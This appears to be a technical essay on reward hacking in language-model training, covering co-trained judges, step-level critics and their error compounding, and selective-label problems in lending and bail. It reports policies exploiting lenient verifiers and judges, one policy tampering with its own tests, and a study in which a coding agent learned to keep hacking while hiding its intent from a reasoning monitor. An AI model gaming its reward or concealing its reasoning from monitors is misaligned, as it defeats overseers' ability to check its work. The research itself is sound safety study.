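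In a larger recent test, Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to act as a counselor, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. With that reward model alone, the policy's score on a separate counseling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while its reward kept rising. They also had a language model read samples of the policy's answers every five training steps and write penalties for suspicious habits, such as opening reply after reply with "Okay." With these penalties, the policy finished at 3.80. When they retrained the reward model on the habits discovered this way, reward hacking continued because the policy exploited other faults, and adding penalties still gave better results.

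The labels in the gold-model experiments were also unusually good. In each four-round run, the gold model labeled all 8,000 answers that the policy wrote for comparison. It labeled them immediately and by a consistent standard, and the policy could not alter the labels. The answers included some that the reward model scored poorly, so retraining could correct scores that were too low as well as those that were too high. An operator who learns only from released code changes gets no such correction for safe changes that the judge blocked, and may wait weeks for corrections on the changes that were released.

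Human comparisons are messier than the gold model's. Both limit what the reward model can learn, and from human comparisons it can learn only what the raters notice. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a question about how US presidential elections work. The models scored a fluent answer that wrongly gave the number of electors as 270 much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. Another round of comparisons would correct this only if the raters knew that there are 538 electors.

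## A judge trained alongside the model it scores

When developers retrain a reward model in rounds, each version can stay frozen for thousands of steps. Co-training removes most of that delay by updating the evaluator and the policy together during one training run, often every step or every few steps, so the policy has little time to exploit any single version of the evaluator.

People can't label new answers at that pace, so the corrections have to come from an automatic source, such as a rule, an answer key or another model. What the evaluator learns depends heavily on how reliable that source is.

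### Updating the reward model at every step

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, trained small language models on math problems with known answers. Their 1.5-billion-parameter reward model takes the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution as input, and estimates whether the solution is correct. Before co-training, they trained it on about 58,700 solutions for which a rule-based checker and a larger language model had given matching labels.

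Each step of Cooper has two stages. In the first, the policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, the reward model scores them, and the policy shifts toward those that scored above the average for that problem. In the second, the reward model trains on one new pair of solutions per problem:

1. Math-Verify, the rule-based checker, extracts the final answer from each solution and compares it with the reference. Cooper picks one of the accepted solutions at random as the positive example.
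2. An assistant language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, which makes the negative example. If Math-Verify accepts the rewrite, the assistant tries again.
3. The reward model trains to score the positive example above the negative one, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

For instance, if the policy's correct solution ends with 41, the rewrite might keep most of it but end with 31. The two versions would then differ mainly in correctness, so length or tone would not help the reward model tell them apart. Cooper skips the update for any problem that yields no valid pair.

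Math-Verify suits this role because it rarely accepts a wrong solution. On the math problems in VerifyBench, a benchmark for answer checkers, it accepted 360 solutions, of which 345 were correct, a precision of 96%. But it accepted only 63% of the 549 correct solutions, because it often fails to extract answers written in unusual formats. If it were used directly as a reward, it would penalize many correct solutions. As a source of positive examples, it has to recognize only one correct solution out of 16, so missing others does little harm. A false acceptance would do more harm, because it would teach the reward model to reward a mistake.

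*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) supports this preference for strict checks. It trained policies to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. Each policy trained for 150 steps against a deliberately degraded verifier, while an exact verifier scored every output without affecting the training. The policies exploited verifiers that were too generous toward behavior the policies could produce. One hacked explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. A verifier whose scores ended up 0.3 to 0.4 too low caused no such problem, and the true score rose from 0.73 to 0.88 in one run and to 0.84 in another.

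Math-Verify is less reliable when it rejects a solution. Of the 738 solutions it rejected on VerifyBench, 204 (28%) were correct, yet Cooper relies on a rejection to confirm that each rewrite is wrong. The error rate among rewrites is probably much lower, because the assistant's instructions call for a wrong answer. The negative examples also don't include the policy's own successful tricks. Cooper corrects those only indirectly, by repeatedly training the reward model to favor correct final answers.

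### How much co-training added

On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the policy trained with a frozen reward model reached about 58% accuracy. Around step 120, its accuracy dropped below 52% while its training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. With co-training, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58.05%. In the final results, the frozen version's MATH500 accuracy was even lower, at 29.7%, perhaps because these results come from later in training. Its accuracy on a set of olympiad problems was 1.4%, down from 20.2% before any training.

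Hong and colleagues also avoided the collapse with a simpler method, using Math-Verify itself as the reward, and the policy reached 57.55% on MATH500. Across five benchmarks, the average was 57.5% with the rule and 58.0% with co-training. A second policy, from the Llama family, showed the same half-point difference. When the researchers rounded the co-trained model's scores to 0 or 1, the MATH500 result fell to 57.15%, slightly below the rule's. The experiment is good evidence that anchored updates prevent a collapse, but weak evidence that a co-trained judge improves on the rule that anchors it. Co-training would be more useful where a precise check covers only some cases.

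Hong and colleagues also tested the reward model throughout training. Its accuracy on VerifyBench stayed near 89.7%, which they take as a sign that constant updating did not destabilize it. But the frozen reward model scored 89.4% on the same benchmark, and the policy trained against it collapsed, so again one could not tell from accuracy on a fixed test which judge the policy could exploit.

### Three other sources of truth

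Reference answers can also anchor judgments about how a policy reached its answer. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning*, trained policies to answer questions about documents of up to 128,000 tokens. Such a policy sometimes guesses correctly while citing the wrong passage. Their method, EAPO, makes the policy quote its evidence before it reasons, and a reward model rates the evidence from 1 to 5. The total reward is

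R = 0.1F + 0.3E + 0.6A

where F is 1 for a correctly formatted response, E is the quality of the evidence relative to other responses to the same question, and A is 1 if another language model finds that the answer matches the reference.

Guan and colleagues retrain the reward model every 20 steps on its own recent judgments. They use only the high evidence scores that went with correct answers and the low scores that went with wrong ones.

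With a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, EAPO raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 58.0 to 63.1, compared with 59.2 for training on answers alone. On one benchmark, a version with a frozen reward model stopped improving after about step 50. The co-trained judge helped when its score counted for less than the correctness of the answer. Raising the judge's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 and lowering the answer weight to 0.4 reduced the average to 59.2, the same as training on answers alone.

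For creative writing and role-play, which have no reference answers, *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the judge model unchanged and revises the scoring system around it, including the criteria, how each criterion produces points, and how the points combine. Every five steps, an AI agent called the designer examines recent outputs and their scores for a fault and proposes alternative systems. EvoRS rescores the same outputs under each alternative and adopts one only if it fixes the fault while preserving sensible rewards elsewhere.

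For example, a policy might start inventing statistics. Adding a criterion for factual support may leave the total score high because the other criteria outweigh it, whereas a penalty specifically for invented statistics can lower the total. These changes rely on the designer's diagnosis, checked against recent outputs, and use no human labels.

After training with EvoRS, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 57.0 on WritingBench, compared with 54.9 before training and 56.3 after training with fixed criteria. On the role-play benchmark CoSER, its score rose from 60.9 to 65.7 with EvoRS but fell to 59.9 with fixed criteria. When Li and colleagues took the final scoring system from their run and kept it unchanged throughout a new run, the policy scored only 56.3 on WritingBench and 60.6 on CoSER. The benefit therefore came from revising the scoring system as the policy changed.

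Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, use no outside data during co-training. One model, the Challenger, writes difficult tasks, and another, the Solver, learns to answer them. In each iteration the Judge trains for eight steps on pairs of answers whose order depends on how the models produced them:

- The Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver trains to answer well.
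- An answer built from the Solver's solutions to several subtasks ranks above the Solver's answer in a single attempt, because subtasks should be easier.

These labels depend on the two assumptions being true but not on the Judge's own scores, so an existing bias in the Judge can't directly produce them. The loop uses no outside data, but the Judge starts as an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on preference data.

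A Solver with 4 billion parameters, trained alongside its Judge, averaged 20.8 on open-ended tasks after ten iterations, compared with 16.4 for a version with a frozen Judge and 9.6 before training. On tasks with checkable answers, the corresponding scores were 54.4, 52.7 and 44.9. The frozen version improved at a similar rate for about three iterations and then leveled off. Unlike Cooper's frozen version, it did not collapse, so the benefit of co-training in this experiment was that the Solver kept improving.

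### When the judge and the policy share an error

The main danger of co-training is that the judge and the policy converge on something wrong. Each adapts to the other, so disagreement between them can fall whether they are moving toward the true goal or away from it.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) contains a short proof that a training signal from inside the loop can fail to determine which answers are better. The method trains an evaluator to write yes-or-no criteria that separate the policy's current answers. If a share p of the answers meets a criterion, the criterion earns a reward of p(1 − p), which is highest when the answers split evenly. A criterion that three of four answers meet earns 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Reversing every verdict gives the same reward, even though the answers that ranked highest now rank lowest. The researchers therefore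 add lists of answers in a known order of quality, which show the evaluator which side of a split is better.

An outside check can be flawed, and using it to filter a judge's training data can strengthen the same flaw in the judge. Suppose an automatic check passes any response that contains the reference answer. The policy sometimes names two candidates, such as "Paris or Lyon," when the question has only one answer. These responses are bad, but the check passes 90% of them and the judge approves 40%. As in EAPO, the developers then retrain the judge only on judgments that agree with the check.

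Assume that, among these responses, the judge's approvals are unrelated to the check's verdicts. Out of 100, the judge approves and the check passes 36, while the judge rejects and the check fails 6. The filter keeps these 42 judgments and discards the other 58, of which 54 were correct rejections. Approvals make up 86% of what remains. If the retrained judge reproduces that share, and the developers then repeat the process, the results are:

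| Stage | Judge approves two-candidate responses | Judge and check disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 40% | 58% |
| After one retraining | 86% | 21% |
| After two retrainings | 98% | 11% |

A developer watching the last column would see steady improvement. Meanwhile, the policy gets more reward for naming two candidates, so it will do that more often.

In general, each retraining multiplies the judge's odds of approving these responses by q/(1 − q), where q is the share that the check passes. Here the factor is 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the check passed only 10% of them, the same filter would reduce the judge's approval rate from 40% to 7% in one round. The filter therefore makes the judge more accurate on a given kind of response if the check is usually right about that kind, and less accurate if the check is usually wrong. The check's overall accuracy may not show which is the case, just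 as a reward model's held-out accuracy may not.

EAPO actually uses a language model to compare answers with references, and that check may not have this flaw, but EAPO's filter has a related one. If the policy guesses the right answer but quotes an irrelevant passage, and the reward model overrates that passage, the two signals agree and the filter keeps the mistaken judgment in the training data.

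*Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026), a related study of AI agents, suggests another way to look for unhealthy co-adaptation: change one component slightly and measure the damage. It followed a policy that had developed alongside a bank of reusable skills. The policy's success rate on household tasks in a text-based simulator rose during training, but small changes to the skill bank also did more damage. The study had no judge, so the parallel is only partial, but it shows that two components can perform better together while becoming more dependent on each other's peculiarities.

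### The case against co-evolution

In their April 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues accept that updating the evaluator helps with the changing distribution of the policy's answers. But they argue that, without external grounding, co-training can collapse into shortcuts that the policy takes and the evaluator rewards. They conclude that co-training needs either outside preference data or an evaluator trained adversarially, specifically against the policy's exploits.

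In an experiment by Baker and colleagues, a monitor that read a coding agent's written reasoning was good at detecting reward hacking. But once training also rewarded the agent for satisfying the monitor, the agent could learn to keep hacking while leaving its intentions out of its reasoning. This is strong evidence that a policy can adapt to better oversight by becoming harder to monitor, but weaker evidence about mutual adaptation, which also requires the evaluator to drift.

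The survey relies on *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) for its claim that outside data is needed. *URPO* trained one model both to write answers and to grade them. The training data included answers with known rankings, and the model earned more reward the closer its own ranking came to the known one. The resulting model graded slightly better than a separately trained reward model, scoring 85.2 against 83.6 on the RewardBench benchmark. The survey treats this work as a demonstration that self-generated rewards often fail, but Lu and colleagues say more cautiously that a model without external data might exploit weaknesses in its own reward system.

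A newer experiment runs counter to the survey's warning. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update their reward model at every step with no outside labels. For each prompt, they train it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward model became more accurate, even though this training might be expected to reinforce its existing errors. Its accuracy on a separate preference dataset rose from 69.2% to 78.6%, compared with 72.3% for the original model. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on a chatbot benchmark rose to 34.5%, compared with 28.4% with a frozen reward model.

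Two design features may explain why self-labeling helped. First, the reward model received the policy's internal activations as well as the text. A version without them reached a win rate of only 31.0%. Second, Huang and colleagues updated only the scoring layer and the component that reads the activations. This kept the underlying language model fixed and limited how far the judge could drift. The chatbot run was also short, with 51,200 sampled answers. The result shows that a loop without outside labels doesn't always collapse, but the experiment didn't test what happens when the whole judge can change over a long run.

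Outside grounding doesn't have to be flawless either. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained a policy on number puzzles in which it could tamper with its own tests. Part of the reward came from a second model that learned to distinguish the policy's outputs from demonstrations, 10% of which contained reward hacking. The policy's hacking rose around step 30, then fell back to near zero. The researchers suggest that once hacking became common, it helped the second model identify the policy's outputs, so hacking received less reward. Comparison with mostly honest demonstrations can reduce the reward for a trick as it spreads, whereas a flawed check that passes most instances of the trick increases that reward.

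### Measurements from outside the loop

Agreement between the judge and the policy during training can mislead, so results that played no part in training are more informative. Cooper's main outside measure was accuracy on benchmark problems with reference answers. That is enough to reveal the collapse of the version with a frozen judge, but it checks only final answers, so it would not detect a policy that reached them through invalid steps.

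Guan and colleagues examined the steps in responses to 100 questions that both EAPO and the policy trained on answers alone had answered correctly. Three people, who did not know which policy had written each response, judged whether the quoted evidence was sufficient to support the answer. They found it sufficient in 97.3% of EAPO's responses and 92.6% of the other policy's. This directly tests for lucky guesses, which the outcome filter can't remove. But the second policy had no evidence reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from retraining the judge.

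In a separate test of the judge itself, its success rate at picking the best evidence from six options rose from 69% to 74% over 60 steps. "Best" meant the greatest overlap with passages that a stronger model had extracted with access to the correct answer.

Three language models that had no role in EvoRS training graded its final outputs. Li and colleagues also counted reward-hacking patterns from a list they had drawn up in advance and kept hidden from the designer, so the designer could not write rules against those patterns. On writing tasks, the rate was 6.5% after EvoRS training, compared with 7.7% before training and 13.8% after training with fixed criteria. The audit would still miss any pattern not on the list, and the three graders may share biases with the judge used in training.

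Chu and colleagues checked J-Zero's training labels by asking Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better. In the first iteration, its choices matched 87.9% of the labels that put the Solver above the Challenger, but only 21.1% of those that favored answers built from subtasks. The Judge trained on equal numbers of each, so overall agreement was about 55%, little better than chance. Agreement on the subtask pairs stayed below 50% for three iterations, then rose as the Solver became better at subtasks, later reaching 70 to 80%. Agreement on the Solver-Challenger pairs fell to about 66%. The early errors did no obvious harm, though co-training also brought little advantage over a frozen Judge in those iterations.

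The Judge improved from 92.6% to 94.0% on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models. On pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, which suggests that it became less influenced by style. Chu and colleagues also used outside benchmarks to decide when to stop training. They stopped each method once its average score in either domain began to fall, and reported the checkpoint before the decline. An operator without such benchmarks would need another way to notice the decline.

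## Step-by-step critics trained on end results

A single score for the final result gives a policy little guidance when the work took many steps. If an agent edits files for an hour and the tests then fail, the failure doesn't show which edit caused it, and ordinary reinforcement learning makes all of those edits less likely. A process reward model scores each step instead.

People can't label steps by hand fast enough to keep up with training, so many developers train step-by-step critics on end results, which they collect anyway. To get a value for each step, they can run the task to completion many times from that step, or use the critic's own estimates at later steps in place of the result. Errors can compound when the labels come from the critic's estimates rather than from real results.

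### Labels from repeated continuations

Suppose a policy has written three steps of a math solution. To label the third step, the developers have the policy finish the solution eight times from there, and then they check the final answers. If six are correct, the label is 6/8, or 0.75, and they train the critic to predict that number from the problem and the steps so far. Each completion is called a rollout, and an average over random rollouts is called a Monte Carlo estimate.

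The label estimates the step's value, which is the expected sum of the rewards that follow:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the situation, a is the step taken, and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards from that point on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and γ is 1, the value is the policy's chance of answering correctly after taking the step.

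With eight rollouts and an even chance of success, the label has a standard error of 0.18. That is a lot of noise, but the label is correct on average, and four times as many rollouts would halve the error. The main drawback is the computation, which *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) puts at about ten times as many rollouts per step as sampling whole answers would need. The labels also go out of date as training proceeds, because a stronger policy would succeed more often from the same step.

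### When the critic supplies its own targets

Bootstrapping avoids the extra rollouts. The critic looks one step ahead and uses its own estimate of what comes next as the training target. In Q-learning, the best-known version, the target for taking step a in situation s is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum runs over every action a′ available there. The critic can learn from a single recorded step, even if nobody finished the task. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, list process reward models trained this way, including VerifierQ, which applies Q-learning to stored data.

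Taking the maximum of noisy estimates tends to inflate the result. Suppose ten possible actions all have a true value of 0, and the critic's estimate for each contains independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54, as in the earlier calculations of selection on noisy scores. In those calculations the inflated estimate affected one choice, but Q-learning also uses it as the target for the previous step.

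Suppose the critic's estimates for the last step come from real results, so that they are noisy but correct on average. With a discount of 0.9, the targets one step earlier average 0.9 × 1.54, or about 1.4, although the true value is still 0. If the estimates learned from those targets contain fresh noise of the same size, the best of ten now averages 1.4 + 1.54, and 0.9 times that is the target for the step before. The overestimate grows with distance from the end:

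| Steps before the last one | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 12.2 |
| 50 | 13.8 |

The error levels off at the value b that another step leaves unchanged. Solving b = 0.9(b + 1.54) gives b just under 13.9. Only discounting stops the growth. With γ = 1, each step would add another 1.54 without limit.

Real critics usually do better than this because their errors are partly shared. If a critic overrates all ten actions by the same amount, picking the highest adds no further overestimation. Developers can also replace the maximum with the average value of the actions the policy takes, so that independent noise cancels out. But a policy trained against the critic gradually shifts toward the actions the critic overrates, which brings back much of the effect of the maximum.

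Errors in Monte Carlo labels don't compound in this way, because each step's label comes from real results. A policy that picks the highest of ten noisy labels still tends to pick an overestimate (the winner's curse), but that overestimate isn't used to compute the labels for earlier steps.

### Two critics instead of one

The standard remedy uses two critics with separate errors. In double Q-learning, critic A chooses the action and critic B estimates its value. A probably overestimates the action it chose, but B's errors did not affect the choice. In the ten-action example, B's estimate of the chosen action averages 0, so no overestimation builds up.

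This correction can overshoot and produce an underestimate. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, with the same noise as before. The higher of a single critic's two estimates averages 1.20. Under double Q-learning, A picks the better action only 76% of the time, so B's estimate averages 0.76, below the best action's true value of 1.

A more cautious method, clipped double Q-learning, uses the lower of the two critics' estimates for the chosen action. With ten actions whose true value is zero, this estimate averages −0.05 and reaches about −0.4 after repeated backups at a discount of 0.9, compared with nearly 13.9 for a single critic. But the method lowers the estimate even when there is no selection effect to correct. If only one action were available, a single critic would be right on average, while the lower of two estimates would average −0.56 and settle at about −5.1 over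 many backups.

Underestimates usually do less damage, as with the overly strict verifier described earlier, but they can last longer. Critics' estimates tend to differ most for actions with little data, so using the lower estimate steers the policy away from those actions, and training never collects the outcomes that would correct the estimate.

The second critic also adds computation, and it helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. If A's and B's errors have a correlation of 0.5, B's estimate of A's choice averages 0.77 instead of 0, and the long-run error is about 6.9. Two critics trained on the same outcomes and targets can easily have errors this strongly correlated.

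### A household agent and its critic

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, used Monte Carlo labels to train an agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The method, AgentPRM, works in rounds:

1. The current policy attempts each task several times.
2. Each action gets a label, the average discounted result of all the runs that took that action in the same situation.
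3. A critic trains to predict the labels.
4. The policy trains to choose actions that the critic scores highly, with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy.

The policy and the critic each had 3 billion parameters. The success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1% over three rounds. The rate leveled off within each round, which Choudhury attributes to overoptimization, and rose again after the critic trained on new rollouts.

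In a separate test, Choudhury trained a critic on 10,000 rollouts and kept optimizing against it. After 400 steps, the success rate fell from 82% to 70% while the critic's score on validation tasks kept rising. Compounding can't explain this, because none of the labels contained the critic's own estimates. The more likely cause is the same drift away from the training data that undermines frozen reward models.

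Choudhury also trained several critics on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the policy began to exploit one of them, but all of their scores kept rising. Critics trained on separate rollouts can still share an error if none of those rollouts contained the actions the policy later learned.

The effect of more data is less clear. Choudhury suspected that 10,000 rollouts were too few and trained another critic on 70,000, but reports only its success curve, not whether its score also diverged from success. The paper is also inconsistent about the main results, giving 10,000 rollouts per round in one place and 70,000 in another. The best evidence is indirect and comes from a run with a critic based on 10,000 rollouts, in which success fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then mixed in value estimates based on 70,000 rollouts of a separate reference policy,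 which succeeded 65% of the time. Training became much steadier, and success reached 82%. More rollouts therefore seem to reduce noise in the step values, but the study doesn't show that they prevent the later decline.

### Step rewards from outcome labels alone

Cui and colleagues avoid labeling steps altogether. Their method, PRIME, updates the critic at every training step using only the final verdict on each answer. The critic is itself a language model, and its reward for the token y_t, a word or part of a word, is

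r(y_t) = β log [π_φ(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t)]

Here π_φ is the critic's probability for the token given the text before it, π_ref is the probability from a fixed reference model, and β is a constant set to 0.05. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the critic gives it 0.4, the reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. If the critic gives it 0.1, the reward is about −0.035.

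The critic's token rewards add up to a score for the whole answer, and the critic is trained to make that score predict whether the answer was correct. This training raises the probability of tokens typical of correct answers and lowers the probability of tokens typical of wrong ones, so the critic learns token rewards without any token labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced this idea and found that adding step labels derived from rollouts did not improve results further.

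In each PRIME step, the policy answers 256 math or coding problems four times each, and a rule-based verdict on each answer comes from comparing math answers with the reference or running tests on code. After dropping problems that are too easy or too hard, PRIME updates the critic on these verdicts and trains the policy on both the critic's token rewards and the verdicts. After 240 steps, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 41.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for training on verdicts alone. It also reached the other run's training reward in 40% as many steps.

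To isolate the effect of updating, Cui and colleagues trained a critic in advance on 500,000 extra answers by other models, then used it once frozen and once with continued updates. The frozen critic was highly accurate on the policy's answers at first but lost accuracy throughout training, while the updated one became more accurate and produced a better policy. A third critic did best. It started as a copy of the initial policy, with no training as a critic, and learned only from the policy's own answers during the run, which suggests that current outcomes were more useful here than a large stock of older ones.

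A frozen critic is dangerous here because the policy can increase its reward by writing answers that the critic overrates. Without discounting, the token rewards from any point onward add up to the critic's score for the whole answer minus its score for the part already written. In effect, the policy is rewarded with the real verdict plus the critic's score for the finished answer. Cui and colleagues also tried subtracting the critic's running score from the verdict as a baseline, which makes learning less noisy but does not change which answers it favors on average. That removes the incentive to exploit the critic, but also most of the benefit. In this comparison, the averages were 36.0% without a critic, 36.6% with the critic as a baseline and 37.8% with the critic as a reward.

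PRIME needs a clear success or failure label for each answer. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the approach to agents by training the critic on pairs of runs at the same task, so the training data only has to show which run went better.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a further weakness of critics that score each step separately. Adding up the scores also adds up their errors, and a policy can exploit steps that score too highly. For example, a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 totals 2.0. Adding two needless but harmless-looking steps at 0.9 each would raise the total to 3.8 without fixing the bad step. A method called PURE instead values a solution by roughly its lowest step score, which would still be 0.2.

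Even with PURE, a critic trained on human step labels can fail quickly if it isn't updated. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026), a policy with 7 billion parameters hacked such a critic within 50 iterations, and one with 1.5 billion parameters did so after several hundred. Neither policy visibly hacked a critic trained on the same solutions without human labels, even by the end of training, though a third policy eventually hacked both critics. The researchers haven't established why the critic trained without labels was more robust, but the result shows that careful labeling doesn't guarantee a safe training signal.

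### When a judge scores the steps

Step rewards don't have to come from outcomes. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (October 2026) tested rewards from a language model that judged each turn of a video-editing agent. The agent, a 9-billion-parameter model, edited movie trailers by selecting, ordering or trimming shots, or by adding sound and transitions.

The judge gave a turn +1 for useful new information, a verified correction or real progress on the edit, 0 for routine work, and −1 for a demonstrated error. Other checks scored the finished edit, using the released trailer, a different language model or both. The policy was trained on the outcome signal plus λ times the process signal, each measured relative to other attempts at the same task. One version kept λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates, while another kept it there for 20, lowered it to zero over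 the next ten and left it at zero.

| Training | Runs cut off by a limit | Tool calls per run | Overall score | Score on sound and transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 61 | 0.284 | 0.152 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.3% | 52 | 0.413 | 0.201 |
| Fixed process weight | 44.1% | 166 | 0.334 | 0.239 |
| Process weight phased out | 6.2% | 100 | 0.447 | 0.293 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent kept inspecting frames and gathering evidence, and often ran out of turns or text before delivering anything. The scoring rules help explain this, since they penalized repetition only when the agent ran the same command with the same result three turns in a row. Inspecting another frame could still earn credit.

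Phasing out the weight restored most of the lost performance on selecting and trimming shots, and it beat training on outcomes alone on the other two tasks. The gain was largest for sound and transitions, where runs were longest. There the judge rated 17% of the untrained agent's turns as good and 36% as bad, so a single verdict on the whole run would reward or punish many turns wrongly. Early step rewards apparently taught useful habits, and the later updates taught the agent to finish. But each method was trained only once, so the smaller differences could be chance. Zhao and colleagues also chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, and they needed outcome scores to see it.

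A critic trained on rollouts might have prevented this failure. If the agent had no finished edit by turn 90, most continuations would run out of turns, so the critic would give another inspection a low value however sensible it looked. The judge scored the quality of each turn but had no comparable measure of the agent's chance of finishing.

### Bad steps that end well

Critics trained on outcomes can learn to reward invalid steps that lead to correct answers. Suppose a policy simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, an invalid method that happens to give the correct answer, 1/4. Every continuation from that step ends in a recorded success, so the step gets a label of 1, the highest possible value. More rollouts wouldn't correct the label, because the error doesn't come from sampling noise.

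Liu and colleagues distinguish labels that measure a step's value from labels that measure its correctness. A correct step can have a low value if it leads to a difficult argument that the policy usually fails to complete. A critic trained on end results would then favor an easier but flawed route, whose incorrect steps can have a high value. PRIME has the same limitation, because a flawed method that reliably produces correct answers makes its tokens typical of correct answers.

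Stronger policies also make ordinary mistakes harder to detect, because these policies often recover from them. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time after a sound step and 80% of the time after a mistaken one that it usually notices and repairs, the labels differ by only 0.1. Researchers would need about 100 rollouts from each step to make that gap twice its standard error, and with eight, noise would often hide it. The lower value accurately forecasts the policy's success rate, but it is weak evidence of whether the step was right.

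Some developers add information that end results lack. Liu and colleagues describe methods that keep a label only when rollouts and a language-model judge agree. A judge that recognizes false arithmetic would reject crossing out the sixes, but its own errors would also enter the labels. In other methods they describe, the critic predicts correctness and the chance of success separately. Developers can also approve steps without using outcome data.

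*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should evaluate these critics by their effect on the policy's learning. This test would have exposed the AgentPRM critic, but it would miss the crossed-out sixes if the developers measured success by the final answer, because the policy would get the fraction right every time.

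## Lending and policing: outcomes recorded only where someone acted

Developers can check every answer that a language model writes in training, but a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. The lender's own approvals therefore determine which outcomes it sees. Researchers call such data selectively labeled. Courts have the same problem with bail, because they learn whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them.

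Suppose a group of applicants would repay 80% of its loans, but the lender initially estimates 50% and lends only if its estimate is at least 60%. The lender makes no loans to the group, gets no repayment data, and keeps its estimate at 50% however often it retrains.

If the lender instead overestimates a group's repayment rate, it discovers the mistake by lending. Suppose a second group repays only 50% of its loans, and the lender starts with an estimate of 80%, weighted as heavily as ten past loans. As borrowers default, the estimate falls to 60% after about 20 loans, and lending soon stops. With the same weighting, five loans to the first group would on average have raised its estimate to the cutoff, but the lender never makes them.

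Bad luck can have the same effect as a bad first estimate. Suppose a lender makes five trial loans to each new group and continues only if at least three borrowers repay. A group with a true repayment rate of 80% fails this test about 6% of the time, and the lender then excludes it permanently. A group with a true rate of 50% passes half the time, but the lender discovers that error from later loans. Over many groups, the lender therefore corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates.

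A lender learns whether applicants repay only when it lends to them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a microlending company that wanted to test a machine learning model against its loan officers. When the model would have rejected an applicant the officers had approved, the repayment data showed which was right. But if the officers had rejected an applicant the model would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment data. The company could therefore detect mistaken approvals, which mainly cost it money, but not mistaken rejections, which mainly hurt applicants. According to research reviewed in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), testing a credit model only on approved applicants also misstates its accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

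Retraining can even lower the estimated chance of repayment for people who were wrongly rejected. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with an example in which every applicant would repay, and applicants are of two types, making up 10% and 90% of the total. The model has a single weight, which raises the estimate for the small type and lowers it for the large type by the same amount. With a weight of 0.1, the estimates are 52.5% and 47.5%, so a lender with a 50% cutoff approves only the small type. All of those borrowers repay, so retraining raises the weight to the highest value allowed. If that value is 5, the estimate for the large type falls to 0.7%. The example is extreme, because a more flexible model could have learned about the small type without changing its estimate for the large one. But any model that uses the same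 features for everyone will apply some of what it learns from approved applicants to rejected ones.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

One lender may reject an applicant whom another would have approved. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use such differences to compare a model with human decision-makers. Their method, contraction, has three steps when applied to bail:

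1. Take the cases of the most lenient judges, who released the most defendants and therefore have the most recorded outcomes.
2. Use the model to rank the released defendants by risk, and remove the riskiest until the release rate matches that of stricter judges.
3. Compare the failures among the remaining defendants with the failures among those the stricter judges released.

The method never has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, because the model only "jails" people whose outcomes are on record.

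A companion study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), applied the idea to arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013, counting a missed court date as a failure. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer, which reduced failures by 9.9%. Jailing the same number of extra people, starting with those at highest risk according to the model, would have reduced failures by 20.1%.

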